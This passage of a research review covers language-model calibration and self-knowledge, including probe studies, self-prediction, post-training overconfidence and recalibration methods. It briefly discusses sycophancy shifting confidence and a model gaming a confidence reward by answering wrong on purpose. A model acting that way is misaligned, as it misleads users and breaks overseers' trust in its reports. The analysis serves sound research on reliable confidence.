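Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of the observer's result. The table shows the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka test factual knowledge, and MATH tests mathematics.

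| Target | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models differ | HotpotQA, models differ | Mintaka, models differ | MATH, models differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

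On factual questions where the models differ, the target's own activations almost always predict better than the other models' activations do. When only the three smaller models were compared, this advantage was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew starting around layers 10 to 15, as expected if it came from the process of recalling a fact.

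But the advantage is small, and the probes do badly on these questions. Ashuach and colleagues also report each difference as a share of the room left for improvement, so the scores themselves can be worked out. The target's own probes had AUROCs of roughly 0.71 to 0.80 on the full factual sets but roughly 0.49 to 0.57 on the questions where models differ, which is hardly better than guessing. So most of what the probes had learned was which questions are easy or hard for all these models.

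Choosing these questions also puts the other models' probes at a disadvantage. If an observer's activations contain a signal of its own success, that signal usually helps its probe predict the target's success on the full set. Here it always misleads the probe, because the target is right exactly when the observer is wrong. The observer's private information may therefore cause part of the gap. The gap is still evidence that models have private information about factual recall, but it probably overstates how much the target has.

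In mathematics, a model's own probe had no advantage, even where the models differ. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, other models' probes often did better than the target's own. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that a problem's structure, which any model can detect, determines how hard it is. The answer format could also explain this result. The models answered factual questions in at most 32 tokens but wrote out their working in mathematics, and a probe applied only to the question can't detect a mistake the model makes later.

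Even probes on the target's own activations relied heavily on what a question was about. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained probes on the target's activations for this stripped text. The probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets and 76% on MATH, but fell to chance on GSM1K, where nouns like "savings account" don't indicate which calculation is needed.

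### Stated confidence in current chat models

The probes and finetuned predictors could have found information that a model never uses when it states its confidence. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested stated confidence directly in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models from seven developers, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, whether they could answer each question in six sets covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They accepted only yes or no as a reply.

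On the factual sets, the models largely agreed on which questions they would fail, and differed mainly in how readily they predicted success. Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs to test whether the remaining differences reflected what each model knew about itself. If they did, then when Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't, Claude should be more likely to get it right.

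The comparison has to account for overall ability. If Claude is more accurate and also says yes more often, it will tend to be right when the two models disagree, even if its yeses are unrelated to the particular question. After Moran and Whiting accounted for this, the already small relationship between confidence and performance disappeared. A model's self-assessment matched another model's results about as well as its own.

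The apparent exception in mathematics came entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one other model. The reasoning models were trying to solve the problem before saying whether they could, so the result isn't evidence that they had the information beforehand.

This is strong evidence against useful privileged access in untrained yes-or-no answers, but much weaker evidence about what is inside the models, because a single yes or no discards most of any graded signal. On three of the six sets, a simple classifier using surface features of the models' reasoning about their confidence matched or beat their final yes or no, so that final judgment didn't reflect all the information in the written reasoning.

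*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reached a more favourable result with graded confidence. It grouped questions by how many of three other models had solved them, then tested a model's stated confidence within each group. The average AUROC was 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. Shared difficulty can't explain all of that, but the grouping has only four levels, and difficulty still varies considerably within each. The models also rated each attempt after making it, so they could notice signs of error that an outside reader might notice too.

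### Can a model predict what it will do?

The evidence for privileged access is better when a model predicts its own behaviour instead of its correctness. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts, for example what the second character of their answer would be, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to reply without first writing out their answer to the hypothetical prompt.

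Before finetuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common response. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models to predict it from the same kind of examples. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in strength can't explain the advantage. More data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

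The calibration results bear more directly on the elicitation hypothesis. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A calibrated prediction of the second character would give "a" 70% and "e" 30%. On this kind of task, training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average calibration error from 23.0 points to 8.7, while GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour still had an error of 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely response, not its probability. Llama must have got the probabilities from somewhere else, most obviously from its own answer distribution. According to Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, a calibrated base model can easily estimate that distribution.

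In another experiment, Binder and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to change its behaviour, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they didn't come only from a memorized record of its old behaviour.

They suggest that the model internally simulates its answer and then identifies the property it was asked to predict. That would explain why the model failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the main character of a story it would write. Models also lost their advantage at predicting their own behavior when the question was whether a hint or a challenge like "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted this for itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it for Llama with 76.5%.

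Later studies of other kinds of behaviour have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own responses and each other's, and found no self-advantage. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent self-advantage either. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models from their measured history better than they predicted themselves from the same history. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped to predict it more than explanations by other models, even stronger models, did.

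A model might also predict itself better than other models do without introspecting, because no other model is as similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model's reports matched its own probabilities no more closely than this similarity would predict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the self-advantage to a model's privileged access to its own learned concepts, but argues that these self-prediction results don't show that models are aware of how they process information.

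Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar distinction. They require introspection to involve a representation of the model's own internal states, and point out that a model could predict its own answer by simulating it, without such a representation. The elicitation hypothesis doesn't require one either. If a model can run through its likely answers and report how spread out they are, it is reporting information about its own reliability, whether or not this counts as introspection.

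Singh and colleagues also show that a signal from inside the model can be predictable from the input alone, which does matter for the hypothesis. In an earlier experiment, models had learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels derived from their own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a classifier given only the input words could predict a set of those labels at least as well as the models did.

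Even the best result for self-prediction applies only partly to confidence. To predict the second character of its answer, a model only has to work out what it would say, but whether that answer is right also depends on the world. By simulating its own answer, a model can predict that it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia every time, but it can't learn this way that the capital is Canberra.

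### A firm answer can be firmly wrong

Yax and colleagues trained ten models on this kind of prediction and examined what the trained confidence tracked. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and arithmetic, each in four-option and ten-option versions, and MedMCQA (medicine) with four options. They kept whole topics out of training, so the MedMCQA test questions, for example, covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

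Each model learned to predict, before answering, the probability it would assign to the correct option. The training used LoRA and a linear probe on the final layer's output. On the test topics, the probe's output had the 0.73 correlation with accuracy mentioned earlier, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' written confidence.

The trained confidence followed different things on different questions. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B on four-option questions:

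| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

In medicine, confidence followed how concentrated the model's probability was on one option. In arithmetic, it followed whether the model was right.

A model asked to pick Australia's capital from four options might give 97% probability to Sydney and 1% to each of the others, including Canberra. Its accuracy on the question, as Yax and colleagues measure it, would be 0.01, but its output consistency would be 0.88. Asking again wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the model would say "Sydney" almost every time.

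Now suppose that 80% of the answers the model gives this firmly are right. If its confidence depends only on consistency, the best it can do is give all of them the same value:

$$0.8\times0.97+0.2\times0.01\approx0.78$$

That confidence is well calibrated across the set but 77 points too high for Sydney. Relabelling can't fix this, because the firm right answers and the firm wrong ones have the same label, as all of model A's answers did.

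To do better, the model has to learn from its graded answers which kinds of questions it answers confidently but wrongly. If the training set includes its mistakes about the capitals of Turkey, Canada and Brazil, it could learn to lower its confidence when the capital isn't the country's best-known city. But another model could learn the same rule from the same graded answers.

The MedMCQA results show this problem on a large scale. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was high on questions it reliably got right and lower on those it was unsure about, but it was also high on many it reliably got wrong. The confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even on the many questions where the model's accuracy was close to zero.

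Yax and colleagues attribute the difference between medicine and arithmetic to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test questions multiplied a number of up to five digits by a one-digit number, and the training set included adding a one-digit number and multiplying by a two-digit one. Ophthalmology is much less similar to the other medical topics than these arithmetic tasks are to each other. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on medical and academic questions, confidence followed consistency instead. Similarly, the less an individual test question resembled the training questions, the more confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy.

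The order of learning fits too. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. Later, on the academic and medical sets, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the held-out topics.

Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through the network, because a probe at the end might simply read consistency off the answer probabilities the model computes there. Confidence still followed consistency, but most of the extra tracking of accuracy in arithmetic disappeared. The information about consistency is therefore available well before the output.

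They call following consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state, and following accuracy "third-person", because an observer could learn the same thing from the record. This reading is plausible, but to establish it they would need to train a second model on the first one's record and check whether its confidence follows the first one's consistency equally well on distant questions. They didn't run this test. The second model's confidence might do so to some extent, because models partly share which questions they answer consistently. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that how much a model's answers to a question vary predicts how often other models fail on it better than the model's token-level uncertainty does.

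The results also weaken one way of telling the two accounts apart. If a finetuned model only predicts which questions are hard, it should be confident in its wrong answers to questions that look easy. But a model that bases its confidence on how consistent its answers are will also be confident when it consistently gives the same wrong answer. The accounts differ on questions that are easy for most models but that this one answers inconsistently, where only a difficulty predictor would be confident.

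### Acting on uncertainty

The Delegate Game, where models can pass questions to a teammate, gives some evidence that untrained chat models act on such a signal. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tried to remove the effect of visible difficulty by controlling for the question's topic, length and, where available, human difficulty ratings. For some models, it also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

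After these controls, a model's decision to answer had a correlation of at most 0.3 with whether it had got the question right earlier. The decision correlated more strongly with how concentrated the model's earlier answer probabilities had been, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. The decisions seem to follow how firm an answer is more closely than whether it is correct, which fits the pattern in Yax and colleagues' results.

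Cues about difficulty were often at least as influential, and the models used them badly. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at answering them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever made its team more accurate than the better of the two players alone. The controls were also imperfect, because what college graduates know isn't a close guide to what other language models know.

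A second game tested whether models can tell which answer they would give. Each model was shown a question it had answered before and told that its answer had been wrong, but not what that answer was. To change it reliably, the model had to work out what it had probably said. Many models changed their answers more often than after a neutral request to choose again. None of the alternative explanations tested, such as random guessing or picking an implausible option, fitted the results for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini on either multiple-choice set. But even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

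### Which version survives?

The weak version of the hypothesis stands, because a signal of shared difficulty is enough to predict a model's errors better than chance. The middle version, that the base model's signal already ranks answers about as well as the finetuned model will, needs narrowing. It roughly matches what Yax and colleagues found on questions far from the training questions, where trained confidence mostly follows a property of the model's existing answer probabilities. It fails on questions close to the training questions, because the model learns from answers marked right or wrong which of its firm answers are wrong.

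We can still say that finetuning elicits a signal of how settled the model's answer is. The stronger claim, that finetuning only elicits calibrated uncertainty the model already has, is harder to defend. How often a settled answer is right varies by subject, and the signal doesn't contain that information, so finetuning has to teach the model where settled answers tend to be wrong.

The rival view, that a model only recognizes which questions are hard, is right about much of the performance on ordinary question sets, where a good observer does nearly as well as the model. Its claim that the model uses no private information is probably too strong for factual recall, because models had a small advantage over observers in Anthropic's experiment and in that of Ashuach and colleagues. There is little evidence against the claim for mathematics.

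Whether a model has privileged access to what it knows is also a separate question from whether finetuning only elicits uncertainty it already had. A base model may have learned during pretraining which questions people and other models find hard, and finetuning may only teach it to use that knowledge when stating its confidence. An observer could then match the model on every test in this section, even though finetuning had taught the model almost nothing new.

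## Why are chat models worse calibrated, and is the original signal still there?

Many of the models in the tests of privileged access were chat models, and post-training may have damaged the confidence signal those tests were meant to measure. If post-training destroys a base model's uncertainty signal, later finetuning has to rebuild it from graded answers, but if the signal is only distorted, finetuning may need to do little more than correct it.

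### Why a reward for right answers produces overconfidence

Suppose that on a large group of questions, a base model splits its probability between two answers, 70% and 30%. The first is right 70% of the time and the second 30%, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Now a developer starts reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The model's average reward is

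$$0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$$

If the model always gave the first answer, it would earn an average reward of 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the model towards assigning 100% probability to an answer that is wrong 30% of the time. The pretraining loss would penalize this severely.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains how the usual algorithms produce the same effect. PPO and GRPO, two common forms of reinforcement learning, raise the probability of outputs that score better than expected, and repeated updates can turn a slight advantage into near-certainty. DPO, which had damaged Mistral-7B's calibration, rewards the model for widening the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers beyond where it started. That objective doesn't tie either probability to how often the answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory also gives no reason to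 expect calibration after such training.

Chat models' worse calibration may have causes other than the reward. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. They also blame sycophancy, which shifts a model's confidence towards what the user believes, and benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

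### A distorted scale or a lost signal

The standard repair is temperature scaling. A language model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each option before turning the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number $T$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident but never changes which option it rates most likely. It also preserves the ranking of questions by confidence when there are two options, though this ranking can change slightly when there are more.

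Imagine two more models, C and D, that answer equal numbers of questions from three groups, each with two options:

| Share of answers that are right | Model C | Model C, T = 2.5 | Model D | Model D, T = 5.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.6% | 90% | 99.6% | 72% |
| 70% | 89.3% | 70% | 99.6% | 72% |
| 55% | 62.3% | 55% | 99.6% | 72% |

Model C's scores are 2.5 times too large, so dividing them by 2.5 corrects them completely. Model D, like model A, gives every answer the same confidence, so temperature scaling can only lower that confidence to the model's overall accuracy.

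Both models then have an ECE of zero, so a low ECE after temperature scaling doesn't show that the original signal is still there. A good Brier score or AUROC would be better evidence. So would a single temperature that works on several question sets of different difficulty, because model D would need a new temperature for each set.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested a version of their base model that had been trained with reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless. It looked very badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature couldn't repair, and developers have since used much more of it to train reasoning models.

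A year later, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) included calibration charts for GPT-4 before and after post-training. OpenAI sorted the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D on a subset of MMLU's academic questions into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but the post-trained model was significantly worse. The charts show that a given probability no longer corresponded to the same accuracy after post-training, but not whether GPT-4 still gave its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones.

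### Asking chat models for a number

Even if a chat model's probabilities are distorted, the confidence it states might still be usable. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat, without finetuning the models for confidence. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's probabilities had an ECE of 0.256. When the prompt asked for four guesses and a probability for each, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.065. GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.056.

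Stated confidence mostly improved the scale of the confidence scores and did little to help rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model would be if it answered only the questions it was more confident about, averaged over all cut-offs. ChatGPT scored 0.752 with its probabilities and 0.763 with its stated confidence, and GPT-4 scored 0.820 and 0.815 respectively. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, however, GPT-4's score rose from 0.462 to 0.619.

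For most of these models, Tian and colleagues didn't compare stated confidence with token probabilities, although people often cite the paper as showing that stated confidence beats them. The developers didn't provide token probabilities, so the comparison used semantic confidence from only ten samples. When all ten answers agree, the estimate is 100%, whether the model's actual probability is 95% or 99.99%. Their form of temperature scaling raises each probability to a power, which leaves 100% at 100%. That may be why scaling lowered ChatGPT's ECE on the science questions only to 0.180.

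Stated confidence wasn't always better on trivia. Claude 1's two kinds of confidence had nearly the same ECE, but its stated confidence was clearly less useful for picking out right answers (0.814 against 0.915). For Llama-2-70B-Chat, using stated confidence halved the ECE but also made it harder to pick out right answers.

### Correcting a chat model with its own base model

Researchers have recently used the better-calibrated base model as a reference to recalibrate its chat version, without needing answers marked right or wrong.

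*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to estimate confidence in the chat model's answers, and it does so in two ways. In the simpler one, the base model takes the question and the chat model's answer as input, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens. This requires running a second model. The other method avoids that by training a linear map from the chat model's final-layer activations to the base model's final-layer activations for the same text. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped activations into probabilities.

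*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead fitted a single temperature for the chat model. Its method, Dual-Align, first reads out a prediction at every layer of the pretrained and chat models and compares them. When both models choose the same option, their predictions stay similar through most of the network, and the chat model is only more confident at the end. When they choose different options, their predictions split sharply at some middle layer.

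Matching the final probabilities makes sense in the first case, but in the second it would lower the chat model's confidence in answers that it may have learned in post-training. Dual-Align therefore also compares how each model's support for its answer is spread over the layers after the split, and chooses the temperature that brings the chat model's spread closer to the base model's. This comparison gets more weight on questions where the split is sharper.

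An earlier method, DACA, ignored every question on which the base and chat models disagreed, a median of 29% of questions on the medical set MedMCQA and 47% on the mathematics set MathQA. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps these questions, but gives them less influence on the temperature if the base model assigns the chat model's answer a much lower probability than its own top answer. If the base model assigns 40% to its top answer and 30% to the chat model's, the ratio is 0.75. SupportCal multiplies this by the average ratio for a few other base models. If that average is 0.6, the question gets a weight of 0.45, compared with 1 for a question on which the models agree.

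The weights prevent a failure that occurs when the base model's probability falls mostly on options that the chat model scores below average. In that case, the best match is an infinite temperature, which makes the chat model assign equal probability to every option on every question.

The table gives ECE in percentage points. The last column shows what an ordinary temperature achieves when researchers fit it to marked answers.

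| Method | Chat model | Questions | Before | After | Temperature from marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseCal, base model rescores | Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 17.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| BaseCal, linear map | Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 17.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| BaseCal, base model rescores | Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 34.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| BaseCal, base model rescores | Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 45.3 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
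| Dual-Align | Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 10.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Dual-Align | Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU | 16.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Dual-Align | Gemma-3-27B | MMLU | 23.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| SupportCal | Average of 12 | MedMCQA | 31.9 | 5.1 | – |
| SupportCal | Average of 7 | MathQA | 26.4 | 5.7 | – |

BaseCal does much worse on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and on SQuAD, where Llama-3.1-8B still has an error of about 30 points. BaseCal measures confidence by averaging the probabilities of the words in an answer, which may be part of the reason. If an answer has three predictable words with a probability of 0.9 each and one crucial word with a probability of 0.2, the average is 0.73, but the probability of the whole answer is only 0.15.

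Dual-Align reduced Qwen2.5-32B's error only from 11.3 points to 9.2. It works on multiple-choice questions, and for open-ended ones it has to ask the model whether its answer is true. SupportCal also needs a fixed list of options, and it left an average error of 15 points when models classified the sentiment of tweets.

On some models, averaging the chat model's predictions over different orders of the answer options worked better than SupportCal, without using a base model. On MathQA, this gave Llama-3-8B an error of 1.8 points, against 6.1 for SupportCal, and on MedMCQA it gave Yi-1.5-34B an error of 4.6, against 10.3. In these cases, the chat model's own probabilities evidently still contained most of the information needed for good calibration.

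### What the repairs say about the hypothesis

BaseCal's results on TriviaQA show more directly that the signal survived, and that post-training damaged almost entirely the scale of the chat models' probabilities. The base model rescores the chat model's answers, so both models are judging the same answers. After researchers corrected the chat models' scale with a temperature fitted to marked answers, the chat versions of Llama, Qwen and Olmo had Brier scores of 0.170, 0.185 and 0.194, where lower is better. The base models scored 0.172, 0.179 and 0.195. If post-training had destroyed the signal, the base models should have scored clearly better even after this correction.

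The linear map also shows that the information is still there in an accessible form, since it works only from the chat model's activations and comes close to the base model's calibration. It is less restrictive than a linear probe, with about 17 million weights for Llama-3.1-8B, but Tan and colleagues trained it to reproduce the base model's activations and didn't use information about which answers were right. It lost practically no calibration on question sets it wasn't trained on, whereas the temperature fitted to answers marked right or wrong added nearly 9 points of error when they moved it to another set.

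These results are good evidence that a signal from pretraining survives post-training, as the probes on true and false statements suggested. They are much weaker evidence about finetuning for stated confidence, because these methods all work on the probabilities of answers, and a model can keep those intact without being able to put them into words. The base model's confidence is also only a proxy for the confidence the post-trained model should have. If post-training makes a model better at a subject, matching the base model's confidence will leave it underconfident there.

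Tan and colleagues also found evidence that supervised finetuning can harm calibration, as reinforcement learning and DPO do. Olmo 2's developers released versions of the model from several stages of post-training. On TriviaQA, its calibration error was already 16.3 points after supervised finetuning, then 19.6 after DPO and 21.2 after reinforcement learning. Supervised finetuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but that loss rewards calibration only on text like the finetuning examples, which may be very unlike trivia questions.

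More supervised finetuning can still help. Xie and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-4B, already trained with reinforcement learning, on seven tasks. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO on the same data made the model's confidence less reliable. AUROC also rose from 0.806 to 0.879, which is hard to achieve just by rescaling the model's confidence. This could mean that reinforcement learning had hidden part of the signal, but the finetuning used correct answers to questions from the same seven tasks, so the model may equally have learned something new about them.

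### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another option is to change the reward so that reinforcement learning doesn't cause the problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, give an answer and then state a confidence $q$. Their method, RLCR, adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward:

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An obvious worry is that the model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and so avoid any penalty. To see why this doesn't pay, take an answer with a probability $p$ of being right. The penalty is smallest when $q=p$, and the expected reward is then

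$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This is never below zero, the score for the deliberately wrong answer, and it rises with $p$. So the model scores best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its actual confidence.

A logarithmic penalty doesn't have this property. At $p=0.3$, an honest answer would earn $0.3-0.61=-0.31$, so the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

Damani and colleagues started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, in which each question comes with a set of paragraphs. They also trained a copy with the ordinary reward for correctness. They then tested both on HotpotQA and on six other question sets:

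| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, AUROC | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training with the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence was useless. Its AUROC of 0.50 and ECE of 0.37 at 63% accuracy are what it would have scored by writing "100%" every time. But the probabilities it gave to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. These probabilities were very badly calibrated, but they still contained a signal that was missing from the stated confidence. So on HotpotQA, RLCR may have done little more than what the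 middle version of the elicitation hypothesis describes.

On the other six sets, RLCR's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the answer probabilities did, so it must have drawn on something besides those probabilities. Its calibration on those sets was still poor, with an ECE of 0.21. RLCR also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

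The training data are also consistent with the rival view. For two thirds of the questions, Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. Any careful reader could notice that this evidence was missing, and a model could learn to lower its confidence when it was.

Reasoning about uncertainty was not enough by itself. Prompting the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped that analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from RLCR's calibration reward.

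### A model can't learn from numbers it never writes

RLCR doesn't always work this well. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained. ECE fell during training, but AUROC didn't improve. The model's confidence had only moved closer to its average accuracy.

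They traced this to the numbers that the model wrote before training began. Qwen3-8B and two other reasoning models put nearly all their stated confidence on a few high values, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If the model writes confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that value's logit is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

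where $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing $c_i$ and $J$ is the model's current average reward.

Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time and can state its confidence only as "95%" or "30%". The expected Brier penalty is 0.63 for "95%" and only 0.21 for "30%", but how strongly training pushes the model towards "30%" depends on how often it already writes that value. The push is about 0.106 if it writes "30%" half the time, and about 0.004, or 25 times weaker, if it writes "30%" only 1% of the time. At that 1% rate, there is a 92% chance that "30%" doesn't appear in a batch of eight responses.

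The resulting model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, the model's accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues fixed this with a round of supervised finetuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result. If half the responses to a question are correct, the target is 75% for each correct response and 25% for each wrong one. Because 61% of the targets were 0% or 100%, they drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. They trained the model on the confidence targets for all responses, but to imitate the reasoning only in correct ones.

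Five reinforcement learning methods gave better calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks when they started from this model, with similar accuracy. Damani and colleagues had found limited evidence of the same effect. A short round of supervised finetuning before RLCR raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but lowered accuracy on other subjects.

So a flat AUROC during reinforcement learning doesn't mean that a model has no signal, because the model may just never write the confidence numbers that would show it. But the finetuning that widened the range of those numbers also used answers marked right or wrong, and could have taught the model which questions and responses tend to be wrong. A control that widened the range without linking the numbers to correctness would separate the two effects.

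### Confidence before and after reasoning

The difference between P(IK) and P(True) also matters for reasoning models, which can estimate their chance of solving a problem before they start, or the chance that a particular answer is right once they have it. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to give both estimates, with a separate reward for each. If four of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the estimate before reasoning is 50% in all eight attempts, and the target for the estimate afterwards is 100% for the four right answers and 0% for the others.

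Using the wrong target does more harm to the late estimate than to the early one. Training the early estimate on single results would still move it towards 50% on average, but with more noise. Training the late estimate on the shared success rate would teach the model to be equally confident in right and wrong answers to the same problem, much as Lin and colleagues' sub-task averages did with GPT-3.

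On the mathematics set BigMathDigits, CALIBER cut the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best method that elicits confidence only once. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. With a 30-billion-parameter model, CALIBER again had the best ECE, but not the best Brier score or AUROC. Matching each estimate to its own target helped most on unfamiliar subjects, where it lowered calibration error on every set tested.

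The early estimate is more interesting for the elicitation hypothesis because the model hasn't yet written any reasoning that it could check for mistakes. It is also harder to interpret, because training on each problem's success rate could simply teach the model to recognize hard problems. Comparing it with estimates from an observer model trained on the same success rates would help settle this.

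## How can one tell a learned ability from an unlocked one?

One way to check whether finetuning elicited an ability or taught it is to compare the model with an observer trained on the same results. The same question applies to almost everything post-training improves. Researchers have studied it most in mathematics and programming, and their methods also apply to confidence.

The debate goes back to LIMA, a 2023 experiment by Zhou and colleagues. As Zhang, Shan and colleagues summarize it, finetuning on about a thousand examples recovered most of the quality of large-scale instruction tuning. This result became the best-known evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But making a model behave like a helpful assistant may take less training than teaching it a hard skill, and the debate has since moved to reinforcement learning.

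Both sides need a definition of "already there" that requires more than a nonzero probability. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability, so if that were enough, almost nothing it writes after training would be new. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) use the term "accessible support" for the behaviours a model can produce with a realistic amount of sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits an ability if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creates one if it changes the set.

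Mere reweighting can look a lot like creation. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The best distribution under that penalty is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and a right answer earns 1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that used to succeed once in 22,000 attempts would then succeed about half the time.

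Five tests help to separate the two cases:

| Test | If training unlocked the ability | If training taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Give the untrained model its best chance | It does well with a good prompt or enough attempts | It still fails |
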